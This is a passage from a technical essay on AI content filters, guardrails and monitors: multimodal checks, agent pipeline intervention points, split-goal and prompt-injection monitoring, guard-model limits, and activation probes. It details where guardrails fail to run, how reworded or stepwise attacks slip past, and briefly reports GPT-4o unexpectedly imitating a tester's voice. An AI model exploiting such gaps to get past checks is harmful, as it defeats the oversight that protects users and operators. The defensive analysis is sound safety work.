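Converting a picture to text can also help. In 2024, many vision-language models were language models that already had safety training, with a separate image encoder attached. Gou and colleagues tested five of them on 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless picture that the model didn't need. Four of the five gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the pictures, but all five did so nearly every time without them. Gou and colleagues suspect that the image data changed the models' internal representations so much that safety training on text no longer applied.

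Their remedy, ECSO (short for "Eyes Closed, Safety On"), requires no further training:

1. The model answers the user's question with the picture available.
2. The same model judges whether its answer is harmful. If not, the user gets that answer.
3. Otherwise, the model writes a caption of the picture with the question in mind.
4. The model answers again from the question and the caption, without the picture, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

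On a benchmark where the pictures contain most of the harmful content, ECSO raised the LLaVA-1.5-7B model's share of harmless answers from 48.8% to 86.4%, averaged over the eight categories in the paper's results. The paper gives the starting average as 32.1%, but that figure matches neither its category scores nor its reported gain of 37.6 points. Gou and colleagues left out the categories in which even text-only models did poorly, so the test favours a method that relies on text safety training.

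On the requests with harmless pictures, ECSO raised the same model's rate by 71.3 points, to 91.8%. When Gou and colleagues gave the model both the caption and the picture in step 4, the rate was still 85.6%, so removing the picture added only about 6 points. Most of the gain must have come from the rest of the procedure, which includes a second attempt and an explicit instruction to be harmless. Removing the picture made a larger difference on the benchmark with harmful pictures.

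Self-checking had little effect on ordinary users. On three benchmarks of harmless questions, the models wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of their own answers, and their scores hardly changed.

ECSO also differs from a filter that reads captions because, in step 4, the generator itself has only the caption and cannot act on anything in the picture that the caption omits.

Models that learn from several media together may have less need to convert inputs to text. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes a model that processes text, images and audio in one network. On OpenAI's safety tests, it scored 0.99 for avoiding unsafe output when requests were written and 1.0 when they were spoken. Its training to refuse harmful written requests had carried over to speech without conversion.

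### Transcripts of speech

To moderate voice conversations with GPT-4o, OpenAI transcribed the user's speech and the model's reply, ran its existing text classifier on both transcripts, and blocked the reply if either contained seriously harmful language.

A transcript would not show a change in the model's voice. During testing, the model once burst out with "No!" and then continued in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI therefore added a classifier that compares the model's voice with the approved one while the model is speaking, and ends the conversation if they don't match. In internal tests, it caught every meaningful change of voice, with a precision of 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. OpenAI also built filters to detect music.

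The spoken safety tests missed some of the same things. OpenAI made them by converting written tests to speech with a synthesiser, and it graded only the words of the replies. The score of 1.0 is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe in noisy rooms or with unusual tones of voice. OpenAI reported anecdotal signs that background noise, echoes and interruptions made the model's safety behaviour less reliable.

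A transcript is a better basis for a safety check in some voice systems than in others. In an older design, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* calls a cascaded voice system, one model transcribes the user's speech, another writes a reply from the transcript, and a third reads the reply aloud. A filter can read the same transcript as the model that writes the reply. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode instead used a single model that took in and produced audio, so a filter that read a transcript did not receive the same input as the generator.

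OpenAI's current voice models can listen and speak at the same time. The *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) describes checks on both sides of the conversation as it happens. If a check finds something unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources in text or end the conversation. OpenAI mentions new safeguards for voice but doesn't specify whether the checks use audio, transcripts or both, a point on which the 2024 card was more informative.

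The newer tests cover more of what a transcript omits. Testers examined childlike voices, impersonation and distorted audio with the system's filters turned off, so they were testing the models' own behaviour. Another evaluation replaces synthetic speech with recordings that users agreed to share. OpenAI chose difficult cases in which the earlier voice models had not given ideal responses, and the new models generally did as well or better. OpenAI still transcribes the recordings for this evaluation.

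The guardrails on Microsoft's Foundry platform don't check the prompts or outputs of audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. If a developer passes Whisper's transcript to a chat model, that model's guardrail can check the text, but an app that only displays the transcript needs its own check.

### Frames, transcripts and scene descriptions

A video filter can lose information through frame sampling, transcription and captioning at once. Sora 2 has checks on frames, transcripts and scene descriptions. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) also describes a multimodal model, trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies, that evaluates the generated video. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* mentions checks across multiple frames but gives no number or interval, so outsiders can't calculate how brief an event must be before the filters might miss it.

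OpenAI tested these safeguards by running thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the video model that doesn't refuse requests, then applying the product's filters to the results. Recall ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. The self-harm filters also blocked 5.4% of permitted videos, the highest share of any category, while the extremism and hate filters blocked 0.9%.

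These are good results for the combined filters, but OpenAI doesn't report how much each form of the video contributed. The test may also have missed some losses from frame sampling. OpenAI doesn't specify how it graded the videos, and if the grading relied on the same frames as the filters, a violation that appeared only between those frames would not have counted as a miss.

Meaning can also depend on a video's speech and images together. Suppose a father holding a limp balloon tells his daughter, "Let's blow it up." A filter that reads only the transcript might flag this as a threat, because the transcript doesn't show that "it" is the balloon. A filter that examines only the frames would classify the scene as harmless, but it would do the same if he were talking about something more alarming.

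### Checking the text, the original or both

Checking the converted text makes sense when the generator receives only that text. The filter then has everything the generator can act on, and it can be a text classifier that takes little compute. In a document pipeline, the filter and the generator should use the output of the same extractor. If the filter used markitdown and the generator used python-docx, each could receive passages that the other did not.

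A filter that reads only text will miss some of what the generator uses when the generator works from the original picture or recording. A filter that examines the original can still misinterpret it. The image layer of ChatGPT Images 2.0, for example, missed some violating pictures. Converting to text can also add useful information, such as when text recognition picks out small print that an image classifier overlooks.

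Using both kinds of check costs more to run and can increase over-refusal. If a transcript filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless conversations and an audio filter wrongly blocks 3%, and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9%. A developer can limit over-refusal by giving each filter a narrow task. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, using one classifier to judge the words and another to check only whether the voice was the approved one.

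A developer can also compare the text with the original and investigate any differences, as Prism does when it checks another extractor. For an Office file, the specification resolves most of these differences. A caption always omits most of what a photograph shows, so the comparison would flag every picture unless a model could judge which omissions matter. That model would have to understand the photograph well enough to notice what the captioning model had missed.

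## What can a filter see when a request is spread over tools and agents?

A filter can miss things even when everything in a pipeline is already text. Suppose an employee asks an office agent: "Find the notes from Tuesday's planning meeting, summarise them and email the summary to the project team." The agent searches for the notes, writes the summary, sends it and reports back. A check can run at six places along the way:

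| Where the check runs | What it reads | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The request | The notes and the summary |
| Search call | The search words | What the search will find |
| Search response | The full notes | What the agent will do with them |
| Email call | The summary and the address | The notes, and who is on the mailing list |
| Email response | "Message sent" | Everything the message contained |
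| Final output | "I've emailed the summary to the team" | The summary itself |

In the picture service, a check on the output can catch what the prompt left out, because the output is the picture. This agent's final output is only a report of what it did, and a filter can read that report only after the agent has sent the email.

One possible problem is a step that no check covers. Suppose the notes mention a colleague's medical leave and the agent includes this in the summary it emails. If the only filters are on the user's message and the final output, neither checks the summary. A check on the email call would fix this.

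The other problem is that steps can each be acceptable but break a rule in combination. Suppose the summary contains only the sentence "The budget for the new post is £60,000", and the mailing list includes an outside contractor. Company policy lets the agent read confidential notes and email contractors, but forbids sending contractors anything from those notes. All six checks can pass the task without making an error about their own inputs. The same email would be allowed if the figure had come from a published job advertisement. For the check on the email call, r(x) = r(y), so it must return the same verdict in both cases. Adding more checks of this kind doesn't help, because they also lack the figure's source.

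### Where OpenAI's checks run

OpenAI and Microsoft both use the word "guardrail" for an automatic check. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to its Agents SDK (a toolkit for building agents), the toolkit applies input guardrails only to the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only to whichever agent writes the last reply. A tool guardrail checks only those tools to which a developer has attached it.

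Suppose a reception agent passes the employee's request to a research agent, which passes the notes to a mail agent. A developer worried about what the mail agent receives might give it an input guardrail. That guardrail would never run in this workflow, because the mail agent isn't first. It would run in a test of the mail agent alone, so the developer could easily believe it works.

According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a page of its SDK documentation, tool guardrails cover functions the developer has written, but not tools OpenAI hosts or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. These built-in tools can do a lot of damage. For shell commands and edits, OpenAI's guide recommends human approval instead.

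A guardrail can also finish too late to stop an action. By default, an input guardrail runs in parallel with the agent to save time. If the guardrail needs 800 milliseconds and the agent calls a tool after 600, the tool runs before the guardrail has finished. OpenAI warns that the agent may already have run tools when the guardrail triggers. This differs from a conventional time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which the check comes before the action. Developers can choose a blocking mode, which makes the agent wait for the guardrail's result. That seems the right choice for any agent that can send, delete or buy something before another check stops it.

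OpenAI's main advice for workflows with several agents is to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. In the office example, that means attaching a check to the email tool. The check then runs no matter which agent calls the tool, and it reads the text that will be sent. For sensitive actions, a developer can also require approval, which pauses the run until a person or a policy accepts or rejects the call. Approval works even when an agent nested inside another makes the call.

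For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends a stricter version, in which a separate reviewer receives the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it. The system refuses the action if the review times out. The difficult part is deciding which context the reviewer needs. For example, the email about the £60,000 post is not enough on its own.

### Microsoft's example with violent content

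Of the four intervention points in Microsoft Foundry, the two that cover tool calls and tool responses are still in preview. In Microsoft's example of an agent with no violence filter at those two points, the underlying model has a guardrail of its own:

- The model's guardrail scans user input and final output for violence at the "High" setting.
- The agent's guardrail scans the same two points at the "Low" setting and has no violence control for tool calls or responses.

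According to Microsoft, the agent's guardrail fully replaces the model's, so the "High" setting has no effect.

A user might ask this agent to find chapter nine of a war novel, summarise it and email the summary to a book club. The request contains nothing violent, so the input scan correctly passes it. The tool then returns a gory chapter, and the agent writes a graphic summary and sends it through the email tool. No violence filter scans the chapter or the summary. The output scan covers only the final message, "I've sent the summary to your book club", and correctly passes it.

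The documentation is unclear about whether replacing "High" with "Low" made the filter stricter or looser, so a developer would have to test it. Microsoft describes "Low" as flagging content of low severity and above, which would make it the strictest setting, but also labels it the least restrictive.

An agent inherits its model's guardrail only if it has none of its own. A developer who creates an agent guardrail just to add a check on tool responses must therefore repeat any custom settings from the model's guardrail, or lose them.

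A control can also appear in the settings but have no effect. Checks on tool calls and responses work only if the tool supports them, and Microsoft lists eight kinds of tool that do, including Azure AI Search and Browser Automation. The list does not include tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for linking agents to outside services, though it may have grown since.

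Microsoft's documentation seems inconsistent about whether agents support "spotlighting", a way of marking outside text so that the model treats it as data. The guided set-up turns spotlighting on if the user says that an agent calls external tools, but the overview of guardrails lists it as unsupported for agents. One of the two pages may be out of date.

The text a check reads depends on how the developer formats the request. In Microsoft's chat interface, the filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm scan the latest user message without the earlier ones. The check for malicious instructions inside documents runs only on text the developer has marked as a document. Microsoft estimates that each intervention point adds 50 to 100 milliseconds, so checking all six points in the office task would add roughly 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, which is an acceptable delay for an agent that sends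 email.

### One rule at six points

Covering every step still leaves the quality of the check itself. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, placed one simple rule at six points in a team of models. In their pipeline, a planner divides a question into subtasks, workers handle them with the help of a tool and a shared memory, and a final model combines the answers. The rule checks text as it moves:

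- from the user to the planner
- from the planner to a worker
- from a tool to a worker
- from memory to a worker
- from a worker to memory or to the model that verifies its answer
- from the workers' combined answers to the final model.

At each point, a small program compares every sentence with a list of 20 phrases typical of attacks and takes the highest similarity as the risk score. It blocks the text if the score is 0.60 or more, keeps only the first two sentences if the score is between 0.42 and 0.60, and passes the whole text if the score is below 0.42. This takes about 5 milliseconds and doesn't require a call to a language model.

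Hossain and colleagues made more than 5,700 test runs with five agent models. Each condition used 30 questions, and an attack counted as successful if a harmless marker appeared in the final answer. ChannelGuard's check on tool results blocked all 30 attacks hidden in them, on every model. But few of these attacks would have succeeded anyway. Without ChannelGuard, they succeeded twice on one small open model, Qwen, and never on the other four. Blocking 30 out of 30 is also compatible with a true block rate of about 90%.

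The improvement was much larger for malicious instructions in the user's own message. Attack success fell from 80% to 3% on Qwen and from 77% to 10% on another open model, Llama. On GPT-5, which ran behind the content filter of Microsoft's Azure cloud, it fell from 33% to 17%, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly all the gain on the open models came from the check on user input. When Hossain and colleagues removed that check, success returned to 73% and 77%, while removing any other check changed nothing on those models.

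ChannelGuard barely affected reworded inputs. They succeeded 67% of the time on GPT-5 and 57% on Llama with or without it, and 60% of the time on Qwen, down from 63%. The agent model and the check received the same words, but only the model could interpret them. Putting the same rule at six points can't correct this, because each copy has the same weakness. The two layers in ChatGPT Images 2.0 complemented each other because one checked the prompt and the other checked the picture.

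A classifier based on a language model did much better with reworded inputs, cutting their success rate to zero on the open models and to 43% on GPT-5. But it checked only the user's message, so it would miss anything that entered through a tool. The obvious next design would put a more capable check at all the important points, though each step would then take more compute.

ChannelGuard blocked none of the 30 clean inputs on the open models and one of 30 on GPT-5, and accuracy on 30 maths problems did not change. These samples are too small to show that over-refusal is rare.

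### Keeping track of where data came from

None of these checks would stop the email about the £60,000 post. In June 2026 Microsoft gave a similar example when it published the Agent Control Specification, an open standard for placing checks in agents. A credential for the chat service Slack may be fine for posting a meeting summary, but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Ordinary access control checks only whether the credential permits the call, not what the agent has already read.

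The specification defines eight places for checks, including one for inspecting the full context just before it reaches the model. But each check is independent of the others. If a policy depends on earlier tool calls or on the sensitivity of data the agent has handled, the developer's program must record that history and supply it at every check, in the place the specification provides.

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a system that keeps such a record. Once an agent reads confidential data, the system labels the whole session confidential and blocks a later upload to an outside service.

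A single label is rather coarse, since a company may want to allow some destinations and forbid others. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, give each piece of data a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool produces y from inputs x₁ to xₖ, the new budget is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

where Pass(t) is the most that tool t may pass on, and ∩ keeps only the destinations that all the sets share. Applied to the office example, this gives:

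1. The confidential notes start with the budget {show to user, email staff}.
2. A published job advertisement starts with {show to user, email staff, email anyone}.
3. The agent summarises both. The summary's budget is {show to user, email staff}.
4. The agent tries to email a list that includes a contractor. This needs "email anyone", so the system blocks the call.

If the agent had used only the advertisement, the same email would have gone through. Because the budget is attached to the text, the check gets different inputs in the two cases, and r(x) and r(y) are no longer equal. Budgets can only shrink, so no sequence of permitted steps can give data a destination that its sources lacked, unless someone explicitly approves an exception. Jiang and colleagues prove this for data movements that their program can observe.

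The method does not require understanding the text and adds a median delay of 0.13 milliseconds per call. But a language model can draw on anything it has read, and the program can't tell which parts influenced a sentence, so it applies the tightest restriction to everything the agent writes afterwards. An agent that has read the confidential notes might be unable to send the contractor a lunch invitation. On difficult but legitimate tasks, this caution led to mistaken blocks in 45% of cases, or 20% when the program reset restrictions between tasks.

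In the main test, Jiang and colleagues ran five models three times each on 56 adversarial and 26 legitimate tasks. ChainCaps reduced the attack success rate from between 25% and 68%, depending on the model, to between 0% and 4.8%, and the agents still completed 96% to 100% of the legitimate tasks. Most of the remaining failures occurred when data moved in ways the program could not observe.

These results depend on a manifest for each tool, a file that declares which data the tool returns and where it can send data. With manifests written by experts, ChainCaps blocked every attack in a separate test and let every legitimate task finish. With naive manifests, it blocked 27.3% of attacks and stopped half of the legitimate tasks. The percentages are rough, since they are consistent with a test of only 11 attacks, but *ToolGuardian* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its program could check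 fairly easily whether a single call was allowed, but combinations of calls were harder, and most of the effort went into writing and validating the policy.

### Monitors that read the whole history

Budgets work when the rule is about where data may go. They don't help when someone splits a harmful goal into innocuous-looking requests. The harm then comes from the steps combined, so a check has to interpret the whole sequence to some extent. Intrusion detection had the same problem, and *ChainWatch* (2026) applies its solution to agents by analysing tool calls as a sequence. It also notes that the published tests of three earlier defences for tool servers included no multi-step chains.

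In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated agent histories. Some contained a harmful goal spread over several requests, usually seven. Others contained a prompt injection, in which the agent follows a malicious instruction in a tool result as if the user had given it.

They measured timing as well as recall. A flag counts as timely if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the tool call that completes the goal. A later flag may be useless, because nobody can take back leaked data. The results below are for monitors built on the open model Gemma 4, with false alarms on at most 10% of harmless histories.

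| What the monitor judges | Split goals: recall | Split goals: timely | Injections: recall | Injections: timely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, read alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The intent of all the tasks so far | 96% | 17% | – | – |
| The agent's current action, given the history | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotations selected from the history | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

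A monitor that read one message at a time missed 22% of split goals, and reading the history reduced that to between 4% and 7%. Even 22% is surprisingly low if every step is harmless alone. The user's requests were written to look innocuous, but the monitor read the agent's messages, which usually included some reasoning and may have revealed more.

The monitor that judged the intent of the tasks has no result for injections because it flagged at least 63% of harmless histories at every threshold. Like the harmful histories, these contained a malicious instruction, but the agent had refused to follow it. A monitor that reacts to alarming text can't distinguish obedience from refusal. Judging the agent's action solved most of this problem, which fits OpenAI's advice to put checks next to the side effect.

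The timing figures overstate the problem, because nearly all of the untimely flags on split goals were early, often on preparatory steps, and an early flag still prevents the harm. Early flags do cause over-refusal, though, since they interrupt people before the agent has done anything wrong. Pramod and colleagues found a related problem. When they rewrote the histories so that the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of them on most models.

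A false-alarm rate of 10% would also be far too high for most products, because nearly all their sessions are harmless. The benchmark is synthetic, with one model writing all the agents' messages and tool results. When two models labelled where the harm began in 40 histories, they chose the same message only 67.5% of the time.

Long histories are also harder to monitor. If a monitor rereads the history at each of 70 messages, it reads 70 × 71 / 2 = 2,485 messages in total instead of 70, though caching can save much of that work. Some guard models can't hold a full history. *AgentDoG* (2026) reports that complete histories overflowed one model's limit of 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text). The evaluation instead split each history into turns and called the whole history unsafe if any turn between the user and the agent was unsafe, a rule that cannot catch a harmful combination of acceptable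 turns.

A monitor can avoid rereading by using the agent's own internal activations. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a system, DART, which adds 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step. Another approach, which simulates possible future actions, adds about 6.7 seconds, more than the 3.9 seconds the agent itself takes. But DART requires access to the agent model's internals, which developers who rent a model from another company normally don't have.

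### When the parts come from different suppliers

A company might rent a model from one supplier, use another's filter and connect tools from a dozen more. The vendors' documents leave most of the responsibility with the company that combines the parts. Microsoft's *Connect agents to Model Context Protocol servers* states that Microsoft neither tests nor verifies tool servers made by others and has no responsibility for customers' use of them. It advises customers to permit only the tools they need, require approval for risky operations, read the tool's name and arguments before approving, and keep logs.

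OpenAI similarly warns that applications built with its toolkit do not automatically get the reviewer that checks actions in Codex, its coding agent, so developers have to add their own. A company that uses Codex daily could easily assume the reviewer is included.

Sometimes one supplier's check depends on another's cooperation. Foundry can scan a tool's responses only if the tool supports it. ChainCaps needs an accurate manifest, which depends on both the tool's maker, who knows best what the tool does, and the customer, who knows which data is confidential. A malicious or careless supplier could declare too little in the manifest, and Jiang and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee.

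Changing the model or cloud provider can also remove protection without anyone deciding to. Hossain and colleagues recorded what stopped each of 90 attacks through tools and memory when ChannelGuard was off. With GPT-5 on Azure, Azure's filter stopped 54 and the model stopped the other 36. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model stopped all 90 without such a filter. They call protection that belongs to a model or cloud provider "borrowed safety", in contrast to checks that the application's developer controls.

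If a company moved from GPT-5 on Azure to one of the open models, direct attacks in the user's message would succeed about four times in five instead of one in three. A company that tested only attacks through tools would find almost no change and might conclude that the new system was just as safe. Hossain and colleagues recommend recording which layer stopped each attack and, where possible, testing the system without the provider's filter.

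None of these documents settles who is legally liable when an agent causes harm. They are mostly instructions and disclaimers from companies with an interest in limiting their responsibility. It still makes engineering sense for the developer who assembles the system to be responsible for the combined check, because a supplier that handles only one step often has no record of the others.

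## Can a filter smaller than the generator understand a request as well as the generator does?

ChannelGuard's list of attack phrases rarely matched reworded inputs, which the agent models interpreted with little trouble. A guard model can interpret far more than a list can, but it is usually much smaller than the generator and may still miss something that the generator acts on.

### Why guard models are small

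A filter runs on nearly every request, so its size affects the cost and speed of the whole product. Engineers usually measure size in parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Llama Guard 4, Meta's largest guard model, has around 12 billion parameters. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) points out that models such as GPT-5 are significantly larger. Running a second copy of the generator to check everything the first copy reads and writes could roughly double a service's computing bill.

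Filters also add delay, because the generator may have to wait for the prompt filter, and the user for the response filter. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, write the total as

delay = prompt filter + generator + response filter + 2 × network delay.

In an invented example, each filter takes 100 milliseconds, the generator 500 and each network delay 20, so the user waits 740 milliseconds instead of 500. Khatri and colleagues cite measurements in which real guard models add between 4 and 1,430 milliseconds per turn. One project cut a guard model from 7 billion parameters to 67 million to make it fast enough, and accepted weaker safety.

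### What a smaller model gives up

Some guard models can read only a limited amount of text at once. A 40-page contract might have 25,000 tokens, which is more than the 8,192-token limit that caused problems in the AgentDoG evaluation. The service could split the contract into four pieces, but a piece may not make sense without the others. Suppose page 2 defines "the Property" as a family's home, and page 35 lets a lender sell "the Property" without notice. A filter that reads page 35 without page 2 can't tell what the lender may sell.

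A smaller model also stores fewer facts. If someone asks the picture service for "the woman who reads the evening news in Tallinn", the generator may be able to draw her, while the guard model has no information about her. The gap can be wider in some languages than in others. BeaverTails, a collection of about 364,000 question-and-answer pairs for training and testing filters, is in English. A guard model trained mainly on such data may apply a rule well in English but badly in Estonian, even if the generator handles both languages.

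Some requests take several steps to interpret. To recognise "the manager of the team that won the last World Cup" as a public figure, a filter has to identify the team and then its manager. A small model may have learned both facts and still fail to combine them.

A filter only has to apply a policy, so it doesn't need all of the generator's abilities. A small model trained on plenty of good examples can apply a policy very well, as OpenAI found when it compared traditional classifiers with gpt-oss-safeguard. Small size therefore matters more for rules about public figures, which require knowledge of the world, than for rules about swearing.

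### Sending difficult cases upward

In a cascade, a filter that needs little compute handles the easy cases and sends the others to a more capable one. Suppose the picture service has three stages: a list of banned terms, a small classifier that uses only which words appear, and a guard model. The list takes almost no compute, the classifier takes 1 unit per prompt, and the guard model takes 50. The classifier gives each prompt a risk score between 0 and 1. It blocks prompts that score above 0.65, allows those below 0.35, and sends the rest to the guard model.

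If 10% of prompts fall in the middle band, the average compute per prompt is 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6 units, compared with 50 for running the guard model on every prompt. Widening the band to 30% of prompts raises the average to 16 units but lets the guard model correct more of the classifier's mistakes.

However, this only helps when the classifier is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a fan asks for a picture of a singer by a new nickname. The nickname wasn't in the classifier's training data and the rest of the prompt is harmless, so the classifier gives the prompt a score of 0.02. The guard model might have recognised the nickname, but it wouldn't receive the prompt even if the band were slightly wider.

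*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first stage can send an exchange to the second stage but can't refuse it, so Anthropic could make the first stage very sensitive without annoying users. Anthropic set its threshold to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from internal tests.

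The first-stage model was about a third the size of the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the second uses 3, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. The smallest model in a cascade can therefore use most of the compute, because it processes every exchange.

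A cascade like this also can't catch more violations than its first stage flags. If the first stage flags 95% of them and the second catches 90% of those, overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

### Can any filter judge meaning in general?

Better small models and better cascades should reduce errors, but there may be a limit to what any filter can achieve. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that judging meaning in general is undecidable, which means no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

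One argument starts from language models' ability to read and write computer programs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to properties of what a program does rather than how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Doing something the policy forbids is such a property, so no filter can judge every program correctly.

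The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real systems, where inputs and memory are finite, but they point to the long struggle to detect computer viruses as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too. The theorem also leaves out a filter's option to block any program it can't verify. This is safe but may mean refusing many harmless requests.

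Another of their results does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that a model and its user may share any private convention about what words mean, and that the filter must block a text whenever the reader could recover forbidden content from it. A filter that reads only the output, without knowing the convention, must then allow everything or block everything, because even "the cake is ready" could mean anything if two people agreed on it beforehand. This conclusion depends on requiring certainty, and a filter that estimates probabilities can reasonably let a message about cake through. Glukhov and colleagues also note that the strict result doesn't cover filters that read the user's input along with the output.

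Glukhov and colleagues lastly argue that harmless parts can combine into something harmful, as when an agent's steps are each acceptable but together break a rule. A crossword website that forbids revealing an answer might still give away a five-letter word through five single-letter hints. This is limited in practice because the user must know how the parts fit together, and someone who knows that may already know most of the answer. They conclude that developers should treat filtering as a security problem and also control what users and models can access.

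### Filters with much less computing time than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that a filter running significantly faster than the model it guards can't always tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model, and some source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, for which no such filter can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

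The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve, no matter how many machines work on them. Cryptographers widely believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

Here the filter receives two different texts, unlike in the cases where r(x) = r(y), but it doesn't have enough time to compute the difference that matters. The semantic gap comes entirely from the difference in computing power between the filter and the generator.

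How much faster a filter must be to count as "significantly" faster depends on the puzzle. If the model runs for t steps, the theorem typically covers filters that run for up to tᵋ steps, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.5 and the model takes a trillion steps, the theorem covers filters that take up to about a million. A guard model a hundredth of the generator's size might take ten billion steps, so the theorem wouldn't cover it, though it could with a higher ε. So a developer can't use the theorem to work out how large a guard model needs to be.

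The theorem also shows only that filtering fails for at least one model. The 2025 version acknowledges that the model in the proof may behave in a contrived way. The 2026 version responds that an outside filter should work whatever model it guards, and that real models have also developed unexpected harmful behaviours. This argument is strongest for a regulator or customer who must filter a model they cannot inspect. It is weaker for a company filtering its own model, because the company can examine the model and test it with the filter.

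The theorem concerns specially constructed prompts, so it also doesn't imply that ordinary filters fail on ordinary traffic. A fan who asks for a singer on a stage isn't sending such a prompt, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often a guard model would misjudge a request like that. OpenAI's and Anthropic's measurements are much better evidence of that rate.

The theorem about prompts leaves open whether a filter as capable as the model could succeed. Ball and colleagues object that developers would have to make sure the filter itself was safe, and that if they could trust it, they might as well use it instead of the original model. This is a fair warning, but a filter has a narrower job. Developers can train and test a copy of the model only for judging, and they may be able to trust its verdicts before they would trust it to answer every request.

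Ball and colleagues prove a result about output filters that covers even filters with more computing time than the model. It applies when judging harm takes more computing time than the filter has, for instance because the harm appears only after someone acts on the output. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. The result doesn't apply when harm is easy to recognize, as in many violent pictures, because an output filter is then easy to build.

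Rewriting the prompt doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that edit prompts, provided the edits are mild enough to preserve a hidden watermark in the text. The result doesn't cover a filter that can change anything in the prompt, but such a filter might also discard what the user wanted.

The theorem by Ball and colleagues shows that a fast outside filter can't be guaranteed to work for every model. They conclude that companies must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. There may be good reasons to do so, but the theorem doesn't establish that ratio.

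### Reading the generator's own representation

The theorem about prompts assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals while it runs. A developer with access can let the filter reuse the generator's computation. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations instead of the text.

In an image generator, a filter can read the output of the text encoder, as InGuard does. Stable Diffusion's encoder adds a marker to the end of each prompt. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that the embedding of this marker gathers information from the whole prompt. The marker draws on all the words about equally in the encoder's early layers, and more heavily on the words that matter most for the meaning in later layers. Its embeddings for harmless and adversarial prompts also formed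 distinct clusters.

SafeGuider uses a three-layer network to classify that one embedding. If the network classifies a prompt as unsafe, a search procedure changes words until the embedding is classified as safe, while keeping it as close as possible to the harmless part of the request. At most 5.48% of adversarial prompts succeeded in any test, including tests with kinds of prompt absent from training. The rate for commercial filters ranged from about 2% to 99%. SafeGuider still produced a picture for every harmless prompt, and it also worked with a newer generator, Flux.

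SafeGuider was less reliable at producing safe pictures than at classifying prompts. On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, it removed between 82% and 89% of sexually explicit content, so checking the finished picture would still be useful. The encoder does only the first part of the generator's interpretation. The image model may draw a different face each time from the same embedding, so no classifier can tell from the embedding which face will appear.

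A probe on a language model can use much later stages of processing. Khatri and colleagues built one that takes 4,096 activations from the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, at the last token of each prompt. The probe has 12.6 million parameters, about 0.16% of the model's size. It ran in under a millisecond, while generating an answer typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds.

An F1 score combines recall with precision, and a perfect classifier scores 100%. The probe scored 82.7% on BeaverTails, where guard models with 7 billion parameters scored between 74.7% and 89.9%. On another collection, AEGIS 2.0, it scored 83.5%, slightly ahead of the best guard model at 81.9%. These are impressive results for such a small classifier, though it missed about 19% of the harmful cases in each collection. The comparison probably favours the probe, because it learned from examples in the same collections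 and the guard models' scores came from other papers.

The probe's highest score, 99.1% on WildJailbreak, is the least informative because Khatri and colleagues used only that collection's plain requests, not its adversarial ones. They argue that an outsider can't easily counter a filter that reads internal activations, but they have not yet tested this.

A probe that reads a large model's activations may not handle long texts as well as the model does. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing probe designs had difficulty when they moved from short inputs to long ones. New designs helped with length, but good results on other unfamiliar inputs also required more varied training data. Google DeepMind used these findings to deploy probes that detect misuse of Gemini.

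### Judging an answer together with its question

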